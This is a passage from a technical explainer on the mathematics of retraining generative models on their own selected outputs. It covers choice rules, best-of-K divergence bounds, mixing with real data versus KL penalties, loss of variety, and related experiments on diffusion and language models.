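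The leftover probability must move toward the maximum reward because the average of e^r must approach s e^(r*). If the average stayed above s e^(r*), every output's ratio would settle at the value in the formula, and the total probability would be below 1. If the average stayed below s e^(r*), the probabilities of outputs near the maximum would grow by more than a factor of 1 in every round, and their total would eventually exceed 1. Neither is possible, because the total probability must equal 1.

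Suppose x has density 2(1 − x) in the reference data, so outputs become scarce near the maximum. Then E_ref[1/(1 − x)] is 2, and condensation occurs for s above 1/2. With s = 0.8, 60% of the probability collects at the maximum, and the other 40% is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of x rises from 1/3 to 0.8, and the divergence grows without limit, as it does under hard choice.

If the reference values of x are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, E_ref[1/(1 − x)] is infinite and condensation never happens. With s = 0.8, the divergence settles at about 0.87 nats, even though the top level has zero mass. In the pure loop, zero mass at the top always makes the divergence unbounded, but with reference data, whether it stays bounded depends on how quickly the density of outputs falls near the top.

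Dereich and Mörters also describe how the condensate forms. They assume that the share of mutants within a distance h of the maximum behaves like h^a for small h, with a above 1, and that the initial population is even sparser near the maximum. After n generations, the probability that will form the condensate is still moving toward the maximum as a wave, at a distance of order 1/n from it. The wave's shape approaches a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. In the example above, a is 2, so after 100 rounds the wave is centred about 2% below the maximum. The same calculation gives this shape for a loop that starts from its reference data.

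In *Kingman's model with random mutation probabilities*, the share of mutants varies at random between generations, as the synthetic share would if the supply of reference data fluctuated. Dereich and Mörters report that Park and Krug observed a Gaussian-shaped travelling wave in one case where fitness has no upper limit. The pure loop with normally distributed rewards moves in a similar way, so a fixed share of reference data does not necessarily stop the movement if rewards have no upper limit.

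### Mixing compared with a KL penalty

The RLHF objective also anchors a model q to the initial model p_0, through the penalty w D_KL(q || p_0). Ferbach and colleagues present their two theorems on the mixed loop as a counterpart to this objective, since one shows that reward increases and the other bounds the divergence. Zhao and colleagues likewise compare mixing to a KL anchor.

For unlimited K the comparison can be made exact, but the penalty turns out to have the opposite direction. Consider the model q that maximises

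E_q[e^r] − w D_KL(p_ref || q)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another must not change the objective. The derivative with respect to q(x) must therefore be the same number μ for every output:

e^r(x) + w p_ref(x)/q(x) = μ

Solving for q(x) gives w p_ref(x)/(μ − e^r(x)), which is the limit of the mixed loop when μ = c/s and w = c(1 − s)/s. The loop thus maximises the average of e^r minus a penalty on the divergence that averages over the reference data. The penalty is heavier when the synthetic share is smaller.

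The two anchors give differently shaped distributions. Under the usual penalty, the optimum is an exponential tilt, so each extra unit of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by the same factor. Under mixing, the relative probability levels off at 1 − s for the worst outputs and rises steeply for the best. The table shows both distributions for the earlier model with three outputs, with w set to 0.228 so that both have an average reward of 1.03.

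| | Reference | Mixed loop, s = 0.8, unlimited K | KL penalty, w = 0.228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs with e^r = 1 | 0.900 | 0.240 | 0.126 |
| Share of outputs with e^r = 2 | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.263 |
| Share of outputs with e^r = 4 | 0.010 | 0.724 | 0.611 |
| D_KL(model \|\| reference) | 0 | 2.75 | 2.55 |
| D_KL(reference \|\| model) | 0 | 1.23 | 1.63 |

The mixed loop produces more of the best and worst outputs than training with the KL penalty does, and almost none of the middle one. The middle output is nine times as common as the best one in the reference data, but only one-twentieth as common in the mixed loop's limit. With the KL penalty, it makes up more than a quarter of the total. Each method has a lower divergence than the other in the direction it penalises.

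The difference matters most for outputs that a developer wants to remove. If 1% of the reference pictures are offensive, a mixed loop with s = 0.8 will always produce at least 0.2% offensive pictures, however strongly the choosers dislike them. A developer who relies on mixing therefore also has to remove unwanted examples from the reference data. By contrast, a KL penalty with w = 0.25 makes an output about 3,000 times rarer relative to another output whose reward is 2 higher.

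## What the number of compared samples changes

The guaranteed gain from one round of the pure loop is proportional to (K − 1)/K. This factor is 1/2 for K = 2 and always below 1, so showing the chooser a thousand pictures instead of two less than doubles the guaranteed gain. The actual effect of a larger K depends on the choice rule. The table shows one round of the two-output example, where the good output has e^r = 3 and initial probability 0.1, and the bad output has e^r = 1.

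| K | Good outputs, Luce choice | Divergence, Luce choice | Good outputs, hard best-of-K | Divergence, hard best-of-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.01 | 0.190 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.186 | 0.03 | 0.344 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.214 | 0.06 | 0.570 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.231 | 0.07 | 0.815 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.247 | 0.09 | above 0.999 | 2.30 |
| Unlimited | 0.250 | 0.09 | 1 | 2.30 |

Under Luce choice, the share of good outputs levels off at 25%, the result of an exponential tilt. Under hard choice, it keeps rising until the model produces only good outputs.

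### Why Luce choice levels off

Luce choice amounts to adding random noise to every reward and choosing the highest score. Soft best-of-n sampling is the same procedure, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) mentions this description, known as the Gumbel-max trick, as a motivation for it.

The noise must follow a Gumbel distribution. A Gumbel variable G is −log T, where T is an exponentially distributed waiting time with mean 1. The output with the largest r(x_i) + G_i is therefore the one with the smallest T_i e^(−r(x_i)), which is the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate e^(r(x_i)). The probability that a given event comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's formula.

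The same argument shows that the largest noise term among the K compared outputs tends to increase with K. The first of K events, each with rate 1, arrives at rate K, so the largest of K Gumbel variables is distributed like log K plus a single Gumbel variable.

This explains why a chooser who sees 100 good outputs and 900 bad ones still picks a bad one 75% of the time, as calculated earlier. The best noisy score among the good outputs is log 3 + log 100, or 5.70, plus a Gumbel variable. The best among the bad ones is log 900, or 6.80, plus another Gumbel variable, so the bad group leads by 1.10 before the Gumbel variables are added. With 10,000 outputs in the same proportions, both scores rise by log 10, so the lead and each group's chance of being picked stay the same.

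This levelling off depends on the shape of the noise. The upper tail of the Gumbel distribution is exponential, so a fixed advantage in reward multiplies the chance of exceeding any very high score by the same factor. The tail of a normal distribution falls faster than exponentially. If the chooser's errors were normal, the same advantage would matter more as K grew, and a good output would eventually win almost every comparison. The reliability of the theory's prediction for very large K therefore depends on how well Luce's formula describes human choices.

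### How large K must be

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the remaining distance between one round with finite K and the exponential tilt:

D_KL(tilt || one round with K) ≤ log(1 + CV²/K)

CV is the coefficient of variation of e^r under the current model, which is the standard deviation of e^r divided by its mean. The proof applies Jensen's inequality to the selection weight, replacing the random total of the other samples' e^r values with its mean. In the example, CV² is 0.36/1.2² = 0.25, so the bound is 0.118 nats for K = 2 and 0.016 for K = 16.

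The paper also claims that the 1/K rate cannot be improved, and supports this with an explicit formula for models with two outputs, in which the divergence equals CV²/K. The running example has two outputs, but the formula is wrong for it. The formula gives 0.125 nats for K = 2 and 0.016 for K = 16, while direct calculation gives 0.038 and 0.001. The true divergence falls almost fourfold when K doubles from 8 to 16, and for large K it falls as 1/K², because the error in the probabilities is proportional to 1/K and KL divergence depends on the square of small differences.

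The 1/K rate is still right as a worst case over all models. Suppose one output has e^r = K and probability 1/K², and all others have e^r = 1. Then CV² is close to 1, and the divergence is about 0.19/K for large K. But this example uses a different model for each K. For any fixed model with bounded rewards, the convergence is faster than the paper claims.

Its bound on the loss of reward is much tighter. If the lowest possible reward is zero and M = e^(r*)/E[e^r] − 1, where r* is the highest reward, then the average reward after one round falls short of the tilted model's by at most a fraction M/(M + K). In the example, M is 1.5, so the bound is 43% for K = 2 and 8.6% for K = 16. The actual shortfalls are 42% and 7.5%. More samples therefore matter until K is large compared with M. If the best output has e^r = 1,000 but is so rare that the average of e^r is close to 1, M is about 1,000 and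 K has to be in the thousands.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar estimate for a loop with competing preferences. For bounded rewards, the selection weight H(x) differs from its limit by at most a constant times √(log K / K), plus a smaller term. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far the rivals' average e^r is likely to differ from its expected value. The bound is conservative because upward and downward deviations largely cancel when averaged over sets of rivals. In the example, the error in the good output's weight is 0.36 for K = 8 and 0.19 for K = 16, so it roughly halves when K doubles.

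Falahati and colleagues also ran a small simulated loop for 20 rounds with K = 16, 32, 256, 512 and 1,024, keeping 2,500 outputs from a pool of 50,000 each round. With K = 16 or 32, average reward rose more slowly and diversity lasted longer. With K = 256 or more, the reward curves almost coincided, which they take as support for using the unlimited-K theory in practice. This threshold is not general, because they multiplied the rewards by 10, which spreads out the values of e^r and increases the K needed. The runs with large K also came close to the maximum reward early on, and curves that have reached the same maximum coincide under any choice rule.

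### A limit on the movement in one round

The Luce columns of the table suggest that a finite K always moves the model less than an unlimited K. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove this for a single round in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*. For any K, the divergence from the model that generated the samples is at most that of the full exponential tilt, provided the tilt's divergence is finite. The rewards need not be bounded.

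Aminian and colleagues had given an earlier bound for rewards between 0 and a maximum. Written in terms of R, the largest ratio between the e^r values of two outputs, it is

log(KR/(K + R − 1))

This bound is the logarithm of the upper limit on the selection weight that allowed a larger synthetic share in the mixed loop. It also levels off as K grows, but at log R, which is 1.10 nats in the example, while the true limit is 0.09 nats. The bound is loose because it depends only on the range of rewards, not on how common the good outputs are. Phan and colleagues illustrate this with eight possible outputs and four ways of assigning rewards to them. The divergence was small when the model already favoured the high-reward outputs and much larger when those outputs were rare, but the older bound was the same in every case.

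A developer can also estimate the divergence from the scores alone. For each set of K outputs, the developer computes the choice probabilities from Luce's formula and subtracts their entropy from log K. The average over many sets is never below the true divergence for that K, and it exceeds the full tilt's divergence by less than log 2. A numerical search suggests that this excess is at most about 0.15 nats. In the example with K = 2, a mixed pair has choice probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 and contributes 0.131 nats. Since 18% of pairs are mixed and the others contribute nothing, the estimate is 0.024 nats, while the true divergence is 0.010. A developer who uses a reward model can calculate the estimate before retraining. If humans choose the outputs, the developer also needs an estimate of their rewards.

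### The divergence of hard best-of-K

Hard choice ignores the size of the rewards, so it is easiest to analyse through ranks. An output's rank U is the fraction of the model's outputs with a lower reward. If rewards are continuous, U is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of K outputs has a rank below u only if all K do, which has probability u^K. Its rank therefore has density K u^(K−1), and selection multiplies the original density of an output at rank u by this factor. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also derives this result.

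The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen outputs, or log K + (K − 1) E[log U]. For a single output, −log U is an exponential waiting time with mean 1. The highest of K ranks corresponds to the shortest of K waiting times, whose mean is 1/K, so E[log U] is −1/K. This gives

D_KL(best-of-K || original model) = log K − (K − 1)/K

The formula log K − (K − 1)/K gives a divergence of 0.19 nats for K = 2 samples, 0.64 for K = 4 and 3.6 for K = 100. Many papers on language models quoted this formula as the exact divergence of best-of-n sampling, including for models with finitely many possible answers. Beirami and colleagues proved that for such models it is only an upper bound.

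The counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n samples are the worse one, which has probability 2^(−n). The divergence therefore cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the value given by the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the running example, the formula gives 1.84 nats for K = 16, compared with a true value of 1.42. The formula is too high in these cases because it assumes that each additional sample could be better than all the earlier ones, whereas a model with few possible outputs soon produces repeats.

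For the same reason, the formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For paragraph-long answers, each with a probability below one in a million, the error at n = 4 is at most 0.000024 nats. For multiple-choice answers, the error can be most of the formula's value.

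*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof that shows when equality holds. One can produce any distribution of rewards by applying a non-decreasing function to an exponential variable. This function turns the largest of n such variables into the highest of n rewards. Applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so the divergence is at most that between the largest of n exponential variables and a single one, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. If the rewards are continuous and each belongs to only one output, no information is lost and the two divergences are equal. The bound also holds when many outputs share a reward, a case that Beirami and colleagues had excluded.

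The same method gives an upper bound of n − 1 − log n for the opposite divergence, from the original model to the best-of-n model. This bound grows almost in proportion to n. For n = 16 and continuous rewards, the usual divergence is 1.8 nats and the opposite one is 12.2. If forgetting follows the opposite divergence, as in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, comparing many samples could cause more forgetting than we would expect from the usual divergence.

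The benefits grow slowly by comparison. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n answer beats a fresh answer from the original model with probability at most n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. Mroueh shows that if the rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², average reward can rise by at most σ√(2D), where D is the divergence. With normally distributed rewards, the best of four outputs is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 is 1.77. Mroueh's bound gives limits of 1.13 and 1.92, so hard best-of-K comes close to the largest improvement its divergence allows.

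### Several small rounds or one large one

Repeating hard best-of-K for t rounds has the same effect as one round of best-of-(K^t). If a fraction F of the model's outputs is below some reward threshold, one round of best-of-K reduces that fraction to F^K. A second round raises it to the power K again, giving F^(K²), and t rounds give F^(K^t).

Repeated selection works like a knockout tournament. The winner of a final between two semi-final winners is the best of four players. In the loop, each model's outputs are distributed like the winners of the previous round, so each new comparison adds a stage to the tournament.

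With hard choice and continuous rewards, the divergence after t rounds is t log K − 1 + K^(−t), which is less than one nat below the general upper bound of t log K.

The two routes require very different amounts of sampling. Each round of best-of-K generates KN outputs to select N for training, so t rounds generate tKN, whereas a single round of best-of-K^t generates K^t N. The table compares ways of reaching best-of-4,096.

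| K | Rounds | Generated outputs per training example, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 16 | 3 | 48 |
| 64 | 2 | 128 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 |

The total amount of sampling needed to reach a given target is proportional to K/log K, which is smallest for K = 3. K = 2 and K = 4 require the same amount of sampling, about 6% more than K = 3, but K = 4 requires half as many retraining runs as K = 2.

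The saving is especially useful for long outputs, because their average quality varies little from sample to sample. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that, for sequences of m independent symbols, the number of samples needed for a given improvement in average reward grows exponentially with m. If a sequence has 100 such symbols and each is good half the time, about one sequence in 25,000 has at least 70 good symbols. Fifteen exact rounds of hard best-of-2 correspond to best-of-32,768, so the resulting model would produce such a sequence about 72% of the time. Choosing the better of two candidates for each symbol would make 75% of the symbols good on average, but the reward model would have to score every symbol separately.

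Under Luce choice, rounds and samples are not interchangeable in this way. In the running example, three rounds with K = 4 raise the share of good outputs to 51%, while a single round with K = 64 leaves it below 25%, because one round cannot shift the distribution further than the exponential tilt, however many samples are compared.

### Distilling best-of-N into a model

Best-of-N sampling normally leaves the model unchanged and generates N answers for every one it returns. Distillation trains the model to produce such answers directly, so the model generates only one sample per answer. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta fine-tuned its language model Llama 2 on best-of-N outputs. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind use the tournament property to distill best-of-N sampling in small steps.

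Sessa and colleagues connect best-of-K to RLHF. With continuous rewards, the density K u^(K−1), where u is an output's rank, is proportional to e^((K−1) log u). Hard best-of-K is therefore also an exponential tilt, but of log u instead of the reward. This makes it the optimum of an RLHF objective with log u as the reward and a penalty weight of 1/(K − 1). After t rounds of the hard loop the weight is 1/(K^t − 1), which shrinks exponentially, while under Luce choice with unlimited K it is 1/t. Because log u is very low for the lowest ranks and increases little near the top, Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the method is harder to exploit than ordinary RLHF.

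They give three reasons against distilling a large N in one step:

- The model may over-optimise the reward model, exploiting its errors.
- The formula raises the estimated rank to the power N − 1, which magnifies any error in the estimate.
- Generating best-of-N examples becomes too expensive.

Aminian and colleagues saw the first problem when they tested best-of-N sampling without retraining. They used a one-billion-parameter language model, and another AI system judged the chosen answers. With a weak reward model, performance fell when N was large, and the softer Luce choice made the drop smaller.

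The iterative version of BOND instead fixes n at a small value, such as 2. It trains the model towards the best-of-2 distribution of an "anchor" model, replaces the anchor with the newly trained model after a set number of steps, and repeats. This differs from the pure loop with hard choice only in the training objective. The loop's maximum-likelihood step minimises only D_KL(best-of-N || model), while BOND also minimises D_KL(model || best-of-N), which it estimates using the scores of the model's own outputs.

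In a test on summarising news articles with N = 8, Sessa and colleagues compared maximum likelihood, the opposite divergence, and an equal mix of the two. The mix reduced both divergences and raised the reward ranks about as much as the opposite divergence alone did. Maximum likelihood alone raised them less. The three objectives have the same optimum if the model can represent the best-of-N distribution exactly, so the difference comes from imperfect training. On Google's Gemma models, a practical version of BOND achieved a better balance of reward and divergence than standard reinforcement learning methods. This supports training in small, repeated steps, but the comparison changes both the objective and the step size, so it does not isolate the benefit of a small n.

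### What a small K buys

In the pure loop, a small K makes the model change more slowly, which gives a developer more opportunities to stop. Under Luce choice, a small K also uses samples efficiently. In the running example, good outputs become the majority after five rounds with K = 2 and after three rounds with K = 4 or K = 8. This takes 10 generated outputs per training example with K = 2, 12 with K = 4 and 24 with K = 8.

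In the mixed loop, if every comparison uses new outputs, the condition s < 1/K means that the model generates fewer outputs per round than there are training examples. A training set of N examples contains sN chosen outputs, each selected from K generated ones, so the model generates sKN outputs, which is less than N when s < 1/K. A developer can still choose whether to compare a given number of outputs in many small groups or a few large ones.

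The table shows the long-run results under hard choice with continuous rewards, starting from the reference distribution. The average percentile is the average rank of the model's outputs among the reference data. It is 50 without selection.

| K | Synthetic share s | Generated outputs per training example | Average percentile | Divergence | Growth of the very best outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
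| 2 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 61.1 | 0.087 | 3.0 times |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 59.0 | 0.053 | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 57.5 | 0.058 | 4.0 times |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 51.9 | 0.013 | 4.8 times |

For the same number of generated outputs, K = 2 raises the average percentile most and needs the least reference data, 60% of the training set compared with 80% for K = 4. The model also diverges most from its initial version. But with a synthetic share of 0.35 instead of 0.4, the K = 2 loop has a higher average percentile than the K = 4 loop, diverges less and needs fewer generated outputs.

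Small groups require more decisions, however. For every 100 training examples, the K = 2 loop with s = 0.35 needs 35 choices and the K = 4 loop needs 20, which matters if people do the choosing. Small groups also increase the frequency of the very best outputs less, making them 2.2 times as common in the K = 2 loop, compared with four times as common in the K = 4 loop. A developer who wants rare excellent answers more than a better average therefore has a reason to compare more samples at once.

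## What happens in real training, where the fit is not exact

The theory so far assumes that each new model reproduces the distribution of the chosen outputs exactly. In practice, the developer has a limited number of chosen outputs, a neural network cannot represent every distribution, and training often stops before the fit is complete. As a result, the loop can lose its best outputs, exceed the reward ceiling the theory predicts, or produce less variety among equally good outputs.

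### Losing good outputs by chance

If a kind of output is missing from a finite training set by chance, it is lost permanently. When that kind has probability q among the chosen outputs, the probability that N independent picks all miss it is (1 − q)^N. Ferbach and colleagues kept N = 2,500 images per round, which makes this probability 8% for q = 1/1,000 and 78% for q = 1/10,000.

Selection raises q for good outputs, but often not by enough to get them into the training set. In the two-output example, the good output has e^r = 3 and the bad one e^r = 1. If the good output starts with probability 1 in 10,000, its selection weight under Luce choice with K = 2 is almost 1.5. The first training set then contains 0.375 good outputs on average, and has a 69% chance (e^(−0.375)) of containing none.

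Good outputs that survive the first round can still disappear later. While they are rare, each one leaves about 1.5 copies in the next training set on average, and the number of copies roughly follows a Poisson distribution. Let z be the probability that all the descendants of a single copy eventually die out. This happens if the descendants of each of its own copies die out, so

z = e^(−1.5(1 − z))

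The solution is z = 0.417, so the loop loses the good output with probability e^(−0.375 × 0.583), or 80%. With unlimited samples, the model would end up producing only the good output. The table repeats the calculation for other choice rules.

| Choice rule | Growth per round while rare | Lost in round 1 | Lost eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce choice, K = 2 | 1.5 times | 69% | 80% |
| Hard best-of-2 | 2 times | 61% | 67% |
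| Luce choice, unlimited K | 3 times | 47% | 49% |
| Hard best-of-20 | 20 times | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A large K thus has an advantage that the theory for unlimited samples leaves out. Hard best-of-20 selects 2,500 outputs from 50,000, and it misses the good output only if none of the 50,000 is good. Once the best outputs are gone, average reward cannot rise above the reward of the best remaining output.

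Chance also shifts the balance between outputs with equal rewards, which an exact fit would preserve. In an earlier example, the loop ended with 75% mountains and 25% lakes. With N training examples per round, the share u of mountains instead changes at random, and the average of u(1 − u) is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each round. Halving that average takes about 1,700 rounds when N = 2,500, and two or three when N = 4. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) shows that a loop that copies a fixed number of its own samples collapses completely after finitely many rounds. In this example, the loop ends with only mountains 75% of the time, because their expected share stays at 75%.

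A developer can limit this drift by enlarging the training set every round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies this approach for estimates whose errors average to zero. Each round adds variance proportional to 1/N, where N is the size of that round's training set. The total variance grows without limit if N is fixed, but stays finite if N grows slightly faster than the round number. If N grows with the square of the round number, the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the variance from the first round. A loop that begins with 2,500 chosen images would then need 250,000 in round ten.

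### Entropy falls without any reward

Sampling noise reduces variety on average even if every output has the same reward. Entropy measures this variety, and for two equally likely outputs it is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the next model copies just two samples from such a model, half the time the samples are the same and its entropy is zero. Otherwise its entropy stays at 0.69 nats, so the average is 0.35 nats.

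Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so by Jensen's inequality, random sampling errors that average to zero lower its expected value. Larger samples reduce this loss, which is about (M − 1)/(2N) nats per round for M possible outputs and a large sample size N. For the proportions of ten image classes and N = 2,500, the loss is only 0.0018 nats.

Language models adjust their parameters in small steps instead of copying their samples. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for this kind of training. The model generates answers, gives every one a reward of 1, takes a gradient step towards them and repeats. Each step moves the parameters in a random direction, but the average step is zero, so the expected parameters never change. If entropy is concave along every possible step, its decreases outweigh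 its increases, and expected entropy falls. Smaller steps and larger batches reduce the effect.

Huang and colleagues also reversed the sign, giving every answer a reward of −1. The theorem again predicts a decline in variety because the average step is still zero, even though it might seem that variety would increase, since training penalises the most common answers most often. In their experiment, entropy fell in rare but large drops.

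The concavity condition does not always hold. Suppose a model has two outputs and its only parameter is the logarithm of the odds between them. Entropy is then concave only while the more likely output has a probability below about 82%. Above that, the theorem no longer guarantees that the next step lowers expected entropy.

How quickly language models lose variety can also depend on the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight models with one to four billion parameters on their own texts for three rounds. Each model continued 4,200 passages, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. In seven of the eight models, variety depended heavily on the seed. When all texts shared one seed, reused every round, the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique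 fell to between 4.5% and 38%. With a separate seed for each text, it stayed at 98% or above.

The shared seed gave every text the same random numbers, so the same phrases were chosen in many texts. Training made those phrases more likely, and the same random numbers favoured them again in the next round. This single setting broke the theory's assumption that samples are independent. Even with independent seeds, three of the eight models became incoherent, although their texts still scored high on variety.

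### Stopping before the fit is complete

An incomplete fit can favour common outputs over rare ones even without sampling noise. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, which the model gives with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and the developer keeps only correct answers. An exact fit raises the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, keeping their ratio at three to one.

Suppose the model stores one score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula as Luce choice. A gradient step changes each score in proportion to the answer's share of the training data minus its current probability. This difference is 0.45 for the common answer and 0.15 for the rare one, so a step of size 1 raises the ratio of their probabilities from 3 to 3e^0.3, or 4.05. Further training on the same data would bring the ratio back to 3. But if the developer generates new data after every step,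 the ratio keeps rising as long as the model makes mistakes.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes the same feedback in GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. In the paper's toy model with three correct outputs, training concentrated on the one that was initially most common. When all outputs were equally likely at first, the one it concentrated on was determined by chance. A correct answer that has become rare seldom recovers, because most groups no longer contain it. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) finds that RAFT, a method that trains only on the best answers, also widens the gap between likely and unlikely lines of reasoning.

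Training longer on each batch avoids this problem but creates another. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) collected one batch of answers to 1,000 problems and updated two language models on it many times. Exploiting the batch fully took dozens of updates, far more than the handful developers normally use. Later updates drastically changed the probabilities of answers without improving accuracy. A tighter limit on divergence only lowered the best accuracy the models reached.

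A simpler remedy is to remove duplicates, which *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) mentions as a possible way to maintain diversity. If the developer keeps one copy of each distinct correct answer, a rare answer that appears once counts as much as a common one that appears ten times. The next model then no longer fits the distribution of chosen outputs, but this mismatch protects variety.

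### How generalisation breaks the reward ceiling

With an exact fit, the pure loop can produce only outputs that the initial model could already produce. A neural network also gives some probability to outputs that resemble its training examples, so training one in the loop can lead to new ones.

Suppose each output is a number equal to its own reward, and the initial model spreads its outputs evenly between 0 and 1. Every later model must be a normal distribution. After one round of hard best-of-2, the chosen outputs have a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.236. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a 7.9% chance of producing an output above 1, which the initial model never did.

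From then on, each round raises the mean by 0.564 standard deviations and multiplies the standard deviation by 0.826. Average reward reaches the old ceiling of 1 in the fourth round and approaches 1.43, whereas with an exact fit it would approach 1. The limits on the divergence also stop holding. D_KL(p_1 || p_0) is already infinite, because the initial model gives no probability to outputs with reward above 1.

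The same limitation can also prevent almost all progress. Suppose the initial model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the chooser accepts only outputs very close to −1 or 1. The chosen outputs then have mean 0 and variance very close to 1, so the normal distribution that fits them best by maximum likelihood is almost exactly the initial model. It still produces many bad outputs between the two groups of good ones, and average reward hardly changes however often the loop repeats.

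A language model gives almost every possible text a positive probability, so its theoretical ceiling is the best text of the permitted length. In practice, improvement depends on whether a good answer ever appears in a batch. Training on easy problems can help by generalising, which makes correct answers to harder problems more likely. The theory does not capture this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

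In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) looked for such movement in models that write mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks them. For one test problem, they took 16 proofs from each of several trained models and calculated how likely the initial model was to write them. All the proofs were already likely, so training had apparently not led the models to proofs that the initial model would rarely write. But a single problem is weak evidence about the ceiling in general.

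In *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) handle inexact fits by training in repeated rounds. Their target is an exponential tilt of the current model. They consider it generally infeasible to reach this target accurately in one step, because they have only samples and approximate estimates of future reward. So they train towards it for a while, replace the old model with the new one, and calculate a new target. Their rounds serve partly to complete an unfinished fit, whereas the theory assumes that each fit is complete before the next selection.

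### Clusters, moons and photographs

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on two artificial datasets and one set of photographs. The artificial datasets were points in a plane, forming either eight round clusters or two interlocking crescents ("two moons"). A small diffusion model, which generates points by gradually removing noise, trained on 5,000 real points and then on its own selected outputs, for five rounds in total. Each round it generated 10,000 points, and pairwise comparisons (K = 2) reduced them to 5,000.

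For the clusters, the reward was highest inside a circle around one cluster's centre and fell by 10 for each unit of distance outside it. For the moons, the reward was proportional to the probability that a classifier gave to one of the two crescents. With no real data in training, the points collapsed onto the favoured cluster or crescent, as the theory predicts. When half the training data were real, points remained in the other regions and the favoured one became denser.

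This equal mix is just outside the divergence theorem's range, but the ceiling s log(1/m) still applies. If the top reward level contains one of the eight clusters, m is 1/8, and an exact fit keeps the divergence below 0.5 log 8, or 1.04 nats. The pure loop would approach log 8, or 2.08 nats. The results are pictures of the points, so they support the predicted direction of change but not these values.

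In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the initial model trained on 50,000 real photographs. The simulated chooser then kept 2,500 of 50,000 generated images in each of ten rounds, using rewards from a separate classifier that was about 92% accurate on test images.

In one run, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane. The model collapsed to aeroplanes, but more slowly than expected from an exact fit. If the classifier is nearly certain about every image, aeroplanes have a reward of about 5 and other images about 0. If each image takes part in one comparison, then K is 20 and the share of aeroplanes should rise from 10% to 82% in the first round and above 99% in the second. In the experiment, the share reached its maximum only at the end of the loop. Either each comparison involved fewer images, or each retraining moved the model only partway towards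 the chosen images.

Another run rewarded the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gave to any class. The reward did not specify a preferred class, but the class shares became increasingly uneven. Pictures of some classes are easier to recognise, so selecting for confidence also selects for those classes.

The reward was 15 times the confidence, which magnified small differences. Suppose the classifier is 95% confident about every image in one class and 90% confident about every image in another. Their rewards differ by 0.75, so with unlimited K and an exact fit, each round multiplies the odds of the first class against the second by e^0.75, or 2.1. Ten rounds multiply them by about 1,800. If the confidences differed by one percentage point, ten rounds would multiply the odds by 4.5.

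Sampling noise is a poor explanation for the uneven shares. Alone, it would typically move a class's share from a starting value of 10% by about two percentage points over ten rounds. Three independent runs also produced very similar curves, whereas random drift would favour different classes in each run.

The mixed run also used the confidence reward. Its classes stayed about equally common, even though its synthetic share of one third is far above the divergence theorem's limit for K = 20. The real images explain part of this stability. They made up two thirds of the training data, and 10% of them came from each class, so with an exact fit, no class could fall below 6.7%.

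Ferbach and colleagues also measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. FID rose sharply in both pure loops, which usually indicates worse images. But precision, which measures how realistic the generated images are, rose in all the runs. They attribute most of the rise in FID to uneven class shares. Over ten rounds, selection therefore seems to have mattered more than the accumulation of errors. They did not report D_KL(p_t || p_0), so the experiments do not test the predicted divergence.

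### Filtered fine-tuning of language models

Developers of language models were running versions of this loop before the theory appeared. In STaR (2022), a model writes one solution to each problem, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on the correct solutions. When the model fails a problem, it is shown the answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. RAFT (2023) samples several answers to each prompt, keeps those with the highest reward and continues training the current model on them. ReST (reinforced self-training) also appeared in 2023, and Meta used the approach for Llama 2 under the name "rejection sampling".

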